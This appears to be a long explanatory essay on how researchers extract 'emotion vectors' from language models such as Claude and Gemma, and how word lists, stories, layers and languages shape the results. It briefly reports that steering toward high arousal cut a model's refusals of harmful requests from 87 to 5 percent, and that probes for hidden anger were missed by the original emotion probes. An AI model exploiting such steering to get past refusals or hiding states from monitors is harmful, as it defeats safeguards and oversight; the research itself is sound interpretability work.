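The researchers' simplest test used twelve messages from imaginary users, each written to evoke one emotion without naming it. In one, a daughter has just taken her first steps ("happy"). In another, someone who has been out of work for 18 months receives an eviction notice ("desperate"). In a third, a friend of twenty years confesses that she made up her entire life story ("surprised"). The researchers compared the model's activation just before the assistant's reply with each emotion vector, and the intended emotion generally stood out. The "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages, which Sofroniew and colleagues attribute to Claude's tendency to answer with empathy.

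The messages avoid their target words but not all emotional language; the one for "loving" mentions feeling "grateful". The result also seems to depend on how the scores are read. When Hollowell tried the same twelve messages on Gemma, none of the intended emotions scored highest, because some probes scored higher than others whatever the message. After Hollowell subtracted each probe's own average, all twelve intended emotions ranked in the top 15. Hollowell thought of that correction only after the first attempt failed, and so treats the corrected result as only suggestive. Hollowell also used a Gemma model without assistant training and measured the scores at the end of the user's message, where Sofroniew and colleagues had found them less informative about the reply.

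The vectors might also carry the plots of the stories along with the emotions. To check this, Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude with twelve of the vectors while asking it, "What just happened?" Claude replied that the conversation had only just begun, in a tone that sometimes matched the vector, and didn't bring up plot details such as engagement rings or fences. When Claude had to complete the sentence "He feels", steering with each vector made its own emotion word more likely, even though that word was banned from the stories used to make the vector.

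These are good reasons to think that the "sad" vector is related to sadness, but much weaker reasons to think that sadness is one of the model's own categories. The researchers chose twelve English words, wrote a scenario for each, and looked for a match. If Claude had a state with no English name that responded to both the eviction and the dead dog, the test would have shown some mixture of "desperate" and "sad", which would have counted as a success. Hollowell quotes Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledging that they can't be sure the vectors "capture all or only the emotion concepts we intend".

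### Testing the vectors on preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues also tested whether the vectors affect which activities Claude says it prefers. They wrote a list of 64 activities, ranging from explaining science in simple terms to helping somebody defraud the elderly, and offered Claude every pair in both orders, for a total of 4,032 choices. They used these choices to give each activity an Elo score, the kind of rating used for chess players. Being trusted with something important scored 2,465, formatting data into tables 1,374, and defrauding the elderly 583.

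They then asked Claude about each activity separately and measured the probes on the words that described it. The "blissful" score rose with an activity's Elo score (*r* = 0.71), and the "hostile" score fell (*r* = −0.74). To test whether the vectors affected Claude's preferences, they split the activities into two halves and steered only on the words describing one half. Steering with "blissful" raised those activities by 212 Elo points on average, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, if Claude had been choosing an activity over a rival half the time, it would choose it about 77 percent of the time after the "blissful" gain and about 15 percent after the "hostile" loss.

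The team repeated this with 35 vectors. The better a vector's score had predicted Claude's preferences, the more steering with that vector changed them (*r* = 0.85). This result would be hard to get if the vectors only reflected emotional text and had no effect on Claude's preferences.

The experiment gives weaker support for the individual labels, because a vector's link with preference depended largely on how pleasant the emotion was, with a correlation of 0.76 between the two. It is good evidence that "blissful" is a pleasant direction and "hostile" an unpleasant one, but the results would probably have been much the same with "joyful" in place of "blissful", or with a pleasant emotion word from a language that divides up happiness differently.

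The strength of the steering is another concern. The main experiment used a strength of 0.5, meaning that the added vectors were half as long as a typical activation. In an appendix, the researchers had Claude describe the activities under steering. At a strength of 0.3, "blissful" made it call defrauding the elderly "a delightful and heartwarming activity". At 0.5, Claude left out the fraud and wrote about brightening someone's day. Some of the 212 points may therefore come from Claude misreading the activity rather than liking it more.

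In the same experiment, the "blissful" and "hostile" scores predicted preferences about equally well at almost any depth in the model, but steering with the vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. A probe can evidently detect an emotion concept in layers where changing it has little effect on the model's choice.

### What four words can detect

A small example shows what happens to a state that has no word on the list. Suppose that a model's activations had only three numbers, for valence, arousal and reliance on another person, and that researchers had built vectors from four words:

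- excited (1, 1, 0)
- calm (1, −1, 0)
- afraid (−1, 1, 0)
- gloomy (−1, −1, 0)

The four already average to zero, so subtracting the mean changes nothing. Now suppose the model is in the state (0.6, −0.3, 0.9), which is pleasant, fairly relaxed and strongly reliant on somebody else. It resembles *amae*, at least roughly. Its cosine with "calm" is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths:

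(0.6 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.9 × 0) / (1.41 × 1.12) = 0.57

None of the other words scores above 0.19, so a researcher would report that the model is calm. The label is defensible, but it misses most of the state. The state's squared length is 0.36 + 0.09 + 0.81 = 1.26, and 0.81 of that, or 64 percent, comes from reliance, which none of the four vectors measures.

Now add a fifth word, "dependent", at (0, 0, 1). The average of the five vectors is (0, 0, 0.2), and subtracting it turns "dependent" into (0, 0, 0.8) and "calm" into (1, −1, −0.2). The cosines become:

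| Vector | With four words | With "dependent" added |
|---|---|---|
| excited | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| calm | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| afraid | −0.57 | −0.67 |
| gloomy | −0.19 | −0.30 |
| dependent | not on the list | 0.80 |

The best label is now "dependent", and the five vectors span all three dimensions, so together they capture the whole state. The other four vectors have also changed, even though their stories are the same, because the average has moved. The "calm" vector now measures, in small part, the absence of dependence. With 171 words, adding one more would hardly move the average, but adding many near-synonyms could. If the list is heavy with fear words, for example, the "calm" vector partly measures the absence of fear.

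A missing word hides a state only if the vectors for the remaining words don't span its direction. If "gloomy" is removed from the original list of four, the other three vectors still span valence and arousal. A gloomy state would score −1 on "excited" and 0.32 on both "calm" and "afraid", and anyone who looked at all three scores could work out exactly where it was. But someone who looked only for the highest score would find a tie between "calm" and "afraid", which are both poor names for gloom.

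Even vectors that span the whole space can lead a researcher to the wrong name for a state. The real list does contain "dependent", and Claude's vector for it falls in a group that the researchers call "Despair and Shame", next to "desperate" and "worthless". The toy example can reflect this by moving "dependent" to (−1, 0, 1), which makes it unpleasant as well as reliant. The five vectors still span the space, but the *amae*-like state now scores only 0.19 on "dependent" and 0.48 on "calm", so the researcher would again report that the model is calm. The scores contain all the information about the state, but the label is wrong because of the English word's connotations.

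### How much of the model 171 words cover

After subtracting their average, n vectors span at most n − 1 dimensions. The eight emotion directions in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) therefore span at most seven dimensions, and the 28 in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* (2026) span at most 27. The vectors for the 171 words span at most 170, or 3.7 percent of the 4,608 dimensions in Gemma 2 27B.

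That percentage is the chance level, since a random direction in Gemma would have about 3.7 percent of its squared length inside the span, give or take 0.4. Suppose somebody derived a *grima* vector from stories about forks scraping on plates. If 4 percent of its squared length lay inside the span, the vectors for the 171 English words would capture *grima* no better than they capture a random direction. If 90 percent did, leaving *grima* off the list would have lost very little. The real chance level is probably higher, because a model's activations don't spread evenly over all its dimensions. A fairer comparison would use vectors for concepts unrelated to emotion, built from stories in the same way.

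The limit of 170 also flatters the list. In Gemma, the cosine between "afraid" and "scared" is 0.987, so having both adds almost nothing. *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations* gives a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors effectively uses, called the participation ratio. If *p*ᵢ is the share of the variance along the *i*th principal component, then

*D* = 1 / (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + *p*₃² + …)

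A set of vectors with its variance spread equally over ten dimensions would have a *D* of 10. Hollowell reports that the first three components of Gemma's 171 vectors hold 26.7, 13.4 and 11.6 percent of the variance. The squares of these shares add up to 0.103, and the remaining components can only increase the total, so *D*, which is the reciprocal of the total, can't be higher than 9.7.

The weaker dimensions are still in the span, but they depend on slight differences between similar vectors, such as those for "scared" and "frightened", and chance details in the stories could easily distort these differences. Replacing a few of the fear words with "curious", "attentive" and a description of *grima* would reduce coverage only slightly, and might increase it.

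All this assumes that each emotion has its own direction. Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that a blended or complex emotion might instead consist of several representations acting together, or lie outside the residual stream, in the information the model stores about earlier tokens. A model might, for example, represent *fago* as compassion, love and sadness at once. The existing vectors would then capture all three, but not the fact that they belong together.

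### A direction outside the span

Sofroniew and colleagues found an example of something their 171 vectors largely miss, using model-written dialogues in which a character feels one emotion and shows another. In one, Cameron has lost out on a promotion again and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a colleague that the person who got the job will do well in it. The researchers used 15 emotions and generated 100 dialogues for each of the 210 combinations of a hidden emotion with a different displayed one. They averaged activations by hidden emotion and otherwise used the same method as before.

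The vectors that the researchers hoped would capture a character's hidden emotions responded instead to denial of those emotions, in phrases like "I am not angry" from people with good reason to be. Steering the model towards hidden sadness made a bereaved character insist that he was fine. The researchers call these "emotion deflection" vectors, and each has a very low cosine similarity with the story-based vector for the same emotion.

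The researchers then removed the principal components that account for 99 percent of the variance in the story-based vectors. The deflection vectors kept about 80 percent of their length, or about 64 percent of their squared length, the same share that was invisible in the toy example. The share outside the full span could be a little lower, because the last 1 percent of the variance belongs to the span too. What remained still favoured words for the hidden emotion and responded to people hiding it, so it wasn't just noise. The vectors for pleasant emotions were harder to interpret, and some deflection vectors also responded to very positive messages, which the researchers couldn't explain.

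When users complained about Claude's answers and Claude replied calmly, the vector for deflected anger activated during the reply, but the story-based "angry" vector did not. Someone monitoring only the 171 original probes would have seen no sign of anger in the exchange.

The story prompt kept the deflection vectors out of the original span because it required every story to make its emotion clear to the reader. The gap did not come from a lack of vocabulary, since English has plenty of words for hiding one's feelings and the deflection vectors came from ordinary emotions such as anger and sadness. A longer list of words, in English or any other language, would have been subject to the same instruction. The same 171 words can also lead to quite different directions. When the researchers built vectors from dialogues, the vectors for the speaker's emotion were nearly at right angles to those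 for the other person's emotion.

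## How the choice of words and stories changes the results

Sofroniew and colleagues computed the principal components of the 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The first component explains 26 percent of the variance and runs from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second explains 15 percent and runs from serene and reflective emotions to angry and playful ones.

The first two components look like valence and arousal. To check this, the researchers took the 45 words on their list that also appear in a 1977 study of human ratings, and correlated the words' positions on each component with their ratings. The correlation was 0.81 between the first component and valence, and 0.66 between the second component and arousal. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in position that the ratings account for, which is about two-thirds for valence and a bit less than half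 for arousal.

Sofroniew and colleagues don't find this surprising and treat it as a sanity check. They expect that a simple embedding model would show similar structure if applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words alone. Valence and arousal are also what the emotion vocabularies of different languages have most in common, so almost any reasonable procedure should find both. But when researchers change one part of the method at a time, valence nearly always reappears, while arousal often doesn't.

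### The same recipe in another model

When Hollowell changed only the model, to Gemma 2 27B, the first two components explained nearly the same shares of the variance as in Claude. The correlations with the 1977 ratings were 0.72 for valence and 0.67 for arousal. Hollowell also shuffled those ratings among the words 5,000 times, and no shuffle produced correlations as high.

With only 45 words, the estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent intervals run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, and both of Claude's correlations fall inside them. A few words may explain why Gemma's valence correlation is lower. Claude's most pleasant emotions form a separate cluster at the end of the scale, which raises the correlation, while Gemma's continue from the rest without a gap. Hollowell could judge this only by looking at the published chart.

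The arousal figure matches Claude's almost exactly, but Hollowell doesn't count arousal as replicated. Hollowell also required an axis to hold up at different depths in the model and with word lists of different sizes, and arousal failed both tests.

### Changing the words

Principal components depend on the list, because they rank directions by how much the listed emotions vary along them. Suppose a model places emotions by valence, by arousal, and by whether they concern other people or oneself. A researcher starts with four words:

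- ecstatic (2, 1, 0)
- serene (2, −1, 0)
- furious (−2, 1, 0)
- gloomy (−2, −1, 0)

The variance is 4 along valence, 1 along arousal and 0 along the third dimension, so arousal is the second component, with 20 percent of the total. Now the researcher adds four more:

- grateful (2, 0, 1.5)
- proud (2, 0, −1.5)
- resentful (−2, 0, 1.5)
- ashamed (−2, 0, −1.5)

The variance along valence is still 4, but it has fallen to 0.5 along arousal and risen to 1.125 along the third dimension. The second component now separates gratitude and resentment from pride and shame, and arousal is now the third, although none of the original four words has moved. The second component still holds 20 percent of the variance, so two studies can report the same percentage for components that mean different things.

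Hollowell found something similar in Gemma by repeating the analysis on random subsets of 27 words. In about two out of three subsets, arousal moved off the second component. The median correlation between that component and the arousal ratings fell to 0.43, and the middle half of the correlations ranged from 0.19 to 0.65.

Hollowell chose 27 words to test an apparent contradiction. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) had built vectors for 27 emotions in three open models, using GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people had labelled by emotion. Their first component had a correlation of 0.89 with valence, but no single component correlated with arousal above 0.54. Hollowell concludes that the shorter list explains the difference, and the subsets do show that a short list is enough to produce it. Hollowell also found similar arousal correlations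 without the neutral-dialogue step (0.62) and with newer human ratings (0.64), so that step and the choice of ratings are unlikely causes. But Sun and colleagues also used comments instead of stories and read only the last token of each, and either choice could have contributed.

Sun and colleagues' vectors do contain information about arousal. When they combined several components, weighted to match the arousal scores, the correlation rose to 0.87. Fitting several weights to only 27 emotions can produce a high correlation by chance, so testing the resulting direction on new material is fairer. Across 44,728 English words, the arousal direction's correlation with human ratings was only 0.23, compared with 0.71 for valence. Sun and colleagues point out that isolated words may not give a model enough context to estimate arousal.

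The clearest evidence that arousal changes rank without disappearing comes from *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (Hollowell, 2026), which compared six Gemma 2 models. With all 171 words, arousal falls on the second component in all six. When Hollowell recalculated the components from only the 45 rated words, arousal dropped to the third component in all six but still correlated with the ratings at 0.67 to 0.77. The second and third components are nearly tied on this shorter list. Across repeated resamplings of the 45 words, arousal came second in only 25 to 36 percent of samples, depending on the model.

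### Changing nothing but the starting point

The ten emotion families are less stable than the axes. The algorithm that sorts the vectors into families starts from random points, and different starting points give different families. Hollowell ran it 50 times on the vectors from Gemma 2 27B and compared the results using the adjusted Rand index, on which identical groupings score 1. The average score was 0.69 and the lowest was 0.47. Gemma's groupings scored an average of 0.66 against Claude's published grouping, so they agree with it about as well as they agree with one another.

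Both models have families for joy, anger and fear, but the other boundaries are less certain. Hollowell's main grouping gives astonishment its own family, while Claude's puts it with fear. Hollowell's grouping also separates guilt from low mood, which share the "Despair and Shame" family in Claude, and puts hope with contentment. The words that changed family most easily included "infatuated", "embarrassed", "paranoid" and "bored". Human languages differ on boundaries of this kind, and a single run of the algorithm is poor evidence for any of them.

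Many of the fine distinctions on the list also disappear in ordinary text. Hollowell took sixteen fear-related vectors and found the twenty passages where each one peaked most strongly. The resulting 320 entries included only 72 different peaks. "Frightened" and "scared" shared 19 of their 20 passages. Hollowell compares the whole family to "a single racing-heart detector". Where the vectors respond most strongly, the sixteen words seem to correspond to far fewer distinctions in the model, though the vectors might still differ on less extreme passages.

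### Changing the stories

*Where Do Models Find Happiness?* reports an experiment with two small open models, Apertus-8B and Google's Gemma-4-E4B. Each model wrote a set of stories for all 171 emotions, then read both sets. The table gives the highest correlation at any layer, using the first component for valence and the second for arousal.

| Model reading | Model that wrote the stories | Valence | Arousal |
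|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | Apertus-8B | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| Apertus-8B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Apertus-8B | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | Gemma-4-E4B | 0.83 | 0.41 |

The valence figures hardly depend on which model wrote the stories. The arousal figure more than doubles in Apertus, and nearly doubles in Gemma, when the stories are Gemma's. Apertus also does better with Gemma's stories than with its own, so the reason can't be that each model does best with its own writing. The researchers suspect that Gemma's stories vary more in intensity and in physical signs of emotion, but they haven't checked. They had only nine stories per emotion, compared with 1,200 in the original study. They also took the best result from 30 or 40 layers, which inflates every figure in the table.

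Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the stories for the studies of both Claude and Gemma 2, so their nearly identical arousal correlations may partly reflect how Claude writes about calm and excited people. Similarly, Hollowell's six models all processed the same 205,200 stories, which may partly explain why their tables of similarities between emotions agree almost perfectly, with scores above 0.99.

Hollowell measured how much the wording of the stories could explain by splitting the 100 topics into two halves and building a set of emotion vectors from each. The test was whether an emotion's vector from one half was closest to the vector for the same emotion from the other. Vectors built from simple word counts, without a language model, matched the right emotion out of 171 about 88 percent of the time, as well as vectors built from the models' activations did. Leaving out the names of the emotions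 made no difference. Claude evidently uses a recognisable vocabulary for each emotion, whatever the topic.

Hollowell also tested the probes on text that Claude hadn't written, using 831,703 tokens from documents such as web pages and chat logs. For each pair of probes, Hollowell compared how closely their scores rose and fell together with how similar their vectors were. The correlation across all pairs was 0.91. Much of that follows from arithmetic, because two probes that point in almost the same direction must give almost the same score to any text. The check shows that the vectors behave consistently on human writing, but not that human writing would have produced the same vectors.

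### Changing how researchers extract the vectors

Using a layer about two-thirds of the way up, the usual choice, would have failed in Gemma-4-E4B. With Apertus's stories as input, the model's valence correlation peaked in the first half of the network, fell almost to zero by layer 18 of 42, and recovered only to about 0.2 in the final layers. The pattern of similarities between emotions changed much less, so the model probably still represented valence, but the first component no longer tracked it.

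A much smaller choice, whether to round a layer number up or down, can change the result for arousal. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 26 layers, so two-thirds of the way through is layer 17.33. Its arousal correlation is 0.50 at layer 17 and 0.66 at layer 18, compared with 0.67 for the largest model in the series. A researcher who rounded down would conclude that bigger models represent arousal better, although the gap nearly disappears at layer 18.

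Researchers also disagree about whether to record a model's activations while it writes or while it reads. In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models*, Jeong (2026) compared the two approaches using 20 emotions. Jeong recorded activations halfway through an emotional story the model was writing, and at the last token of a prepared passage it was reading. Writing separated the emotions better in all seven models where Jeong could compare the two. In SmolLM2, for instance, the average cosine similarity between emotion vectors was 0.36 for writing and 0.67 for reading.

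Jeong also found that even opposite emotions had positive cosines. The lowest cosine between "happy" and "sad" was 0.32, whereas in Claude opposites such as joy and sadness have negative cosines. Jeong suggests that small models may organise emotion differently, but also warns that their activations tend to point in similar directions, which raises every cosine. The choice of baseline probably matters too. Jeong's formula for the writing method subtracts the average for neutral text, while Sofroniew and colleagues subtract the average over all the emotions.

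Suppose "happy" is at (1, 3) and "sad" is at (−1, 3), where the second number measures how emotional a text is, and neutral text is at (0, 0). Subtracting neutral text changes nothing, and the cosine between the two emotions is (−1 + 9) / 10, or 0.8. Subtracting the average of the two emotions, (0, 3), leaves (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose cosine is −1. Happiness and sadness can therefore look similar or opposite in the same model, depending on what is subtracted.

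Jeong's second study, *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), applied a single reading-based method to twelve small models and 21 emotions. Jeong reports that five of the six model families had very similar tables of similarities between emotions, with rank correlations from 0.74 to 0.92. Correlations were much lower between the reading and writing methods within one model, at 0.36 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.09 in Mistral 7B. Varying eight settings within the writing method, including the number of prompts, story length, layer and baseline, lowered the correlation to between 0.02 and 0.03 in both models.

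Numerical precision also mattered. People often round a model's weights from 16 bits to 8 to save memory. With every other setting matched, the tables from Jeong's 8-bit and 16-bit versions correlated at 0.53 for Llama and only 0.22 for Mistral. But Hollowell compared 16-bit with 32-bit arithmetic in Gemma and got nearly identical vectors. The difference may come from how the stories were written. A small rounding error can change one word of a story, and then everything after it, so Jeong's two versions of each model were probably processing different texts. The models also always chose the most likely next word, which normally produces the same story for the same prompt. Jeong's fifty stories per emotion came from five templates, so they may have included only about five different stories.

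If both tables had captured valence, pleasant and unpleasant emotions would have formed two blocks in each, and the correlation would not have been near zero. Some combinations of settings must therefore have failed to capture emotion. This is a reason to distrust comparisons between studies that use different methods, but not to doubt valence in the studies that found it. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found valence and arousal with another method, recording models as they classified emotional text.

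### Changing the human ratings

The 1977 ratings come from James Russell and Albert Mehrabian, who had 300 people rate 151 emotion terms in English. Sofroniew and colleagues used them as their benchmark, and Hollowell followed in order to match the original study. Two newer and larger sets also cover many of the 171 words. In Gemma 2 27B, they give these correlations between the second component and arousal:

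| Ratings | Words shared with the list | Arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Russell and Mehrabian (1977) | 45 | 0.67 |
| Warriner and colleagues (2013) | 126 | 0.50 |
| NRC-VAD (2025) | 161 | 0.64 |

The arousal axis doesn't depend on one group of raters from the 1970s, though its strength varies. It is less certain that arousal stays on the second component. When Hollowell recalculated the components using only the words in each set of ratings, arousal was on the second component in five of the six Gemma 2 models with the NRC-VAD words, but in only two with the Warriner words. The 1977 ratings also include a third scale, dominance, which neither the original study nor the replication tested.

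In all three sets, people rated English words, a limitation that more raters can't fix. Each rater gives "disgusted" a single rating that covers every kind of disgust, and the "disgusted" vector likewise averages over every kind in the stories. The ratings and the vector could therefore agree perfectly even if the model represented those kinds of disgust separately.

### The model, or the statistics of English words

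Words for related feelings appear alongside similar words. A story about grief will often mention funerals or empty chairs, even if it never uses the word "grief". The geometry of the model's emotion representations could therefore come from the stories' vocabulary rather than from any inference about what the characters feel.

Hollowell averaged Gemma 2 27B's token embeddings over the same stories, without using any of the model's layers. The resulting table of similarities between emotions scored 0.88 against the one from two-thirds of the way up the model. The model's first twelve layers score 0.89, so they add hardly anything by this measure. Valence is already visible at this stage but arousal barely is, and the other five Gemma 2 models show the same contrast. In the four smaller ones, though, the valence correlation was close to zero until Hollowell removed the components found in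 neutral dialogues.

Gemma learned those token vectors during its own training, so they aren't independent of the model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) used GloVe, Word2Vec and fastText vectors, which don't come from a language model. These are word embeddings, like those used to compare English with Polish and French, and were trained on text such as Wikipedia and news articles. Barenholtz represented each story by the average of its words' vectors, which discards word order.

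The stories followed the prompt that Sofroniew and colleagues had used, but an open model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote them. It was worse than Claude at following instructions, and 493 of the 1,300 texts were discarded, almost all because they named an emotion. That left 709 stories about 12 emotions. Barenholtz built a direction for each emotion from stories on most of the topics and tested it on stories on the remaining topics. When a story about the target emotion was paired with one about another emotion, the direction scored the target story higher 84 to 88 percent of the time. Choosing among all 12 emotions gave the correct answer 41 to 51 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for guessing.

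Directions made without stories, using only the vector for a word such as "desperate", were still correct 28 to 33 percent of the time. Barenholtz also ran the test on the GoEmotions comments, and removing every comment that contained an emotion word or a synonym lowered performance by about one percentage point. Banning the emotion word from the stories, as Sofroniew and colleagues did, therefore removes very little of the information that word associations carry.

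These results are a lower bound on what word associations can do, because GloVe gives "sharp" the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Barenholtz didn't run a language model on the same stories, so we don't know how much better one would do on emotion, but a parallel test on sentences about pain gives some idea. Averaged word vectors separated pain from matched controls 85 to 88 percent of the time, and language models did so 91 to 100 percent of the time. The word vectors did much worse, at 66 to 71 percent, when the controls described intensely pleasant experiences. That fits the weak arousal signal in Gemma's token vectors, since both suggest that word associations distinguish good from bad more easily than kinds of intensity.

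Results that averaged word vectors can't reproduce are better evidence about the model. The Tylenol prompts, which differ only in the dose, are one example. Steering is another, though word associations can still explain some of its effects. Sun and colleagues found that steering a model towards high arousal cut its refusals of harmful requests from 87 percent to 5 percent. They attribute this partly to vocabulary. Words that begin a refusal, such as "sorry" and "can't", differ in valence and arousal from words that begin a compliant answer, such as "sure", so steering directly changes how likely the model is to produce them. The preference experiment on Claude is harder to explain this way, because Claude answered with the letter A or B, which have no emotional associations, and steering on the description of an activity still changed which letter it chose.

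### Emotional scenes without emotional words

*AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) presents 480 short texts designed to separate emotions from the words that name them. A clinical psychologist wrote 192 scenes for eight emotions, including rage, grief and admiration. No scene contains a word for its emotion or a close synonym. Each has a neutral twin with the same characters, setting and approximate length. In one scene, a man finds that his daughter's college fund is empty and that his brother signed the withdrawals. In the twin, the fund has grown by four percent and the brother co-signed the original account. The remaining texts are milder versions of some scenes and vivid descriptions with no emotional content, such as one of a lathe cutting brass.

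Keeman checked the scenes with ordinary language software. A classifier trained to recognise emotions rated them as more emotional than their twins, but its top prediction matched the intended emotion only 5.2 percent of the time. On texts that did use emotion words, it was right 82.5 percent of the time.

Language models do much better. Keeman had already tested six models from the Llama and Gemma families on an earlier set of 96 scenes. Probes on the models' activations distinguished the emotional scenes from the neutral ones without error. Sorting the scenes into the eight emotions, which the scenes never named, was only 1 to 7 percent less accurate than sorting texts that contained emotion words, and the gap was smaller in larger models.

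The probes may still be relying on other words in the scenes. The emotional scenes contain more negative vocabulary than their matched counterparts, including "died", "violations" and "withdrawal", and GloVe captures the associations between such words. The probes also reached their perfect score in early layers, where Gemma's emotion geometry still closely resembles that of its token vectors. Testing averaged word vectors on the same scenes would show how much the layers add. Even if the models did clearly better, the comparison would not test the emotion categories themselves, because Keeman chose the eight emotions in advance and each scene is meant to illustrate one of them.

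### Which results depend on the list

Valence appears consistently across different word lists, story writers and ratings, as long as the extraction works. Arousal is also present in most of these models, but whether it forms a separate axis depends on the words and stories a researcher uses. The smaller families of emotions are the least reliable. This makes it hard to tell whether English words divide a model's states correctly, because the evidence is weakest at the boundaries between neighbouring emotions, where languages differ.

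The lists, the stories, the rated words and Keeman's scenes are all in English, as is the text used to train GloVe, so none of these experiments shows whether changing the language would change the results. If the English boundary between two emotions is wrong for a language model, all of these tests share that error.

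## Whether models represent emotion the same way in different languages

A model trained on both Japanese and English might have separate emotion concepts for each language, or one set for both. A shared set might not match English, because the model could have learned it from every language in its training data, including distinctions that English doesn't make. Researchers who compare emotion representations across languages mostly find close agreement, but they have usually chosen emotions that translate easily from English.

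### Whether models work through English

In 2024, Wendler and colleagues studied Llama 2 as it translated between languages other than English. They used the logit lens, which projects an activation from a middle layer onto the model's output vocabulary to show which tokens score highest, and found English words in the middle layers. Many people concluded that multilingual models work in English internally and convert the result at the end.

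More recent work suggests that the answer depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, applied three methods to the same activations, testing up to 12 models and 27 languages. The first was the logit lens, and the second was the tuned lens, which first converts each activation into the form used at the final layer. The third measures which language's typical activations a new activation most resembles, without using the vocabulary. On questions in languages other than English, the logit lens gave English much more weight than the other two methods did. The gap was especially large in Llama 3.1, where the logit lens still strongly favoured English at depths where the resemblance method already favoured the language of the question.

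Each of these methods can bias the results. An activation can lie near an English token even if the model isn't working in English. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final layer, so it may show the output language too early, and the resemblance method may reflect a language's script. Bayazit and colleagues conclude that the methods capture different aspects of how a model handles languages.

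Models also differ in how much probability they give English words when translating between two non-English languages. Llama 2 gave them a fairly high probability in many layers. Aya-23, a more multilingual model, did so less, and Apertus-8B did so least. Apertus would therefore be a good model to search for emotion concepts that don't follow English. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* built emotion vectors in Apertus, but it used the same 171 English words.

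Words from other languages can appear inside a model even when all the input is English. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) reports vocabulary readouts from the middle layers of an audio model, using 948 clips with English prompts. Among readouts that were real words, the top word was English 52.6 percent of the time and Chinese 38.5 percent. For a music clip, the readouts included "music", Chinese *yīnyuè*, Spanish *música* and German *Musik*. The researchers reject the explanation that the method simply favours common Chinese tokens.

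Intervening on activations is a better test of whether languages share a concept. In *When Meanings Meet*, Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues (2026) did this with EuroLLM, a small model trained mainly on European languages. They had it translate the word for "mill" between several pairs of languages, such as Spanish to Chinese, and averaged its activations. Then they had it translate the Estonian word for "skirt" into French while replacing its activations with that average. The model should answer *moulin*, the French word for "mill", if the languages share the concept, but not if it stores "mill" separately for each language.

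Across 256 pairs of concepts, translations made this way were about as accurate as ordinary ones, or better, for most language pairs. The averages came from languages other than English. The method worked from early in training, but its results were worse for languages the model was weaker in.

Körner and colleagues also read the translations and found that some of the apparent improvement came from choosing between a word's senses. French *femme* can mean either "woman" or "wife", and averaging over languages that have separate words, such as Russian and Polish, could add that distinction to a translation from French. If emotion concepts work the same way, a model could distinguish grief from regret while reading Persian, even though *ænduh* covers both. But the experiment used only nouns that had already been translated into every language, so it didn't test concepts that have a word in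 just one of them.

### Twenty-six emotions in English and Chinese

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, made the most detailed comparison of two languages. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into a large set of features, only some of which are active at a time. For each of 26 emotions, they took an English label, such as "joy", and its Chinese counterpart. From records of the words people associate with each label, they kept up to ten whose features most resembled the label's. The emotion's set contained every feature that any of those words activated, and the 26 sets together formed that language's "emotion space".

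In the main analysis of Gemma 2 9B, the English space had 8,249 of the dictionary's 16,384 features and the Chinese space had 7,947, so at most 260 words per language activated about half the dictionary. Many of these features probably have little to do with emotion and respond to something common to many words, such as being a noun.

Two sets this large overlap heavily by chance. If each had been a random draw from the dictionary, the expected number of shared features would be

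8,249 × 7,947 / 16,384 ≈ 4,001

The actual number was 5,662, or 1.4 times as many. The same calculation for other layers and for Llama 3 8B gives larger ratios:

| Model and layer | English features | Chinese features | Shared, by chance | Shared, actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 9 | 8,249 | 7,947 | 4,001 | 5,662 | 1.4 |
| Gemma, layer 20 | 4,595 | 3,789 | 1,063 | 2,899 | 2.7 |
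| Gemma, layer 31 | 2,437 | 1,252 | 186 | 754 | 4.0 |
| Llama, layer 7 | 10,573 | 11,723 | 3,783 | 7,860 | 2.1 |

(The Llama dictionary has 32,768 features.)

Even these ratios overstate how far the overlap exceeds chance, because the calculation treats every feature as equally likely to respond to a word. Some features may never respond to a word on its own. If that were true of about 4,800 features at Gemma's layer 9, chance alone would produce an overlap of 5,662. The overlap at the deeper layers is more convincing, because chance could explain it only if a much larger share of the features never responded to single words.

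The overlap for individual emotions looks stronger. At layer 9, an emotion had about 1,277 English features and 1,353 Chinese features on average. The two sets shared 485 features, compared with about 105 expected by chance. But features that respond to almost any word would appear in every set. Comparing English "fear" with Chinese "boredom" would help show how much of the overlap is specific to the emotion, but Wu and colleagues give figures only for matching emotions.

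They also tested whether the shared features predict how people rate words for valence and arousal, using 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese ones. The shared features predicted the ratings about as well as the entire dictionary of features did, and clearly better than features that belonged to neither emotion space. A statistical model fitted to the ratings in one language also predicted ratings in the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal throughout.

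This is good evidence that Gemma and Llama use some of the same features for pleasant and unpleasant words in English and Chinese, but weaker evidence that the shared features are special. The comparison group consisted of features that none of the emotion words had activated, and many of those may respond to few words of any kind. Features found only in the English space (2,587 at layer 9) or only in the Chinese space (2,285) would have made a fairer comparison. If those features predicted ratings well in their own language, the model would have emotional information that the two languages don't share.

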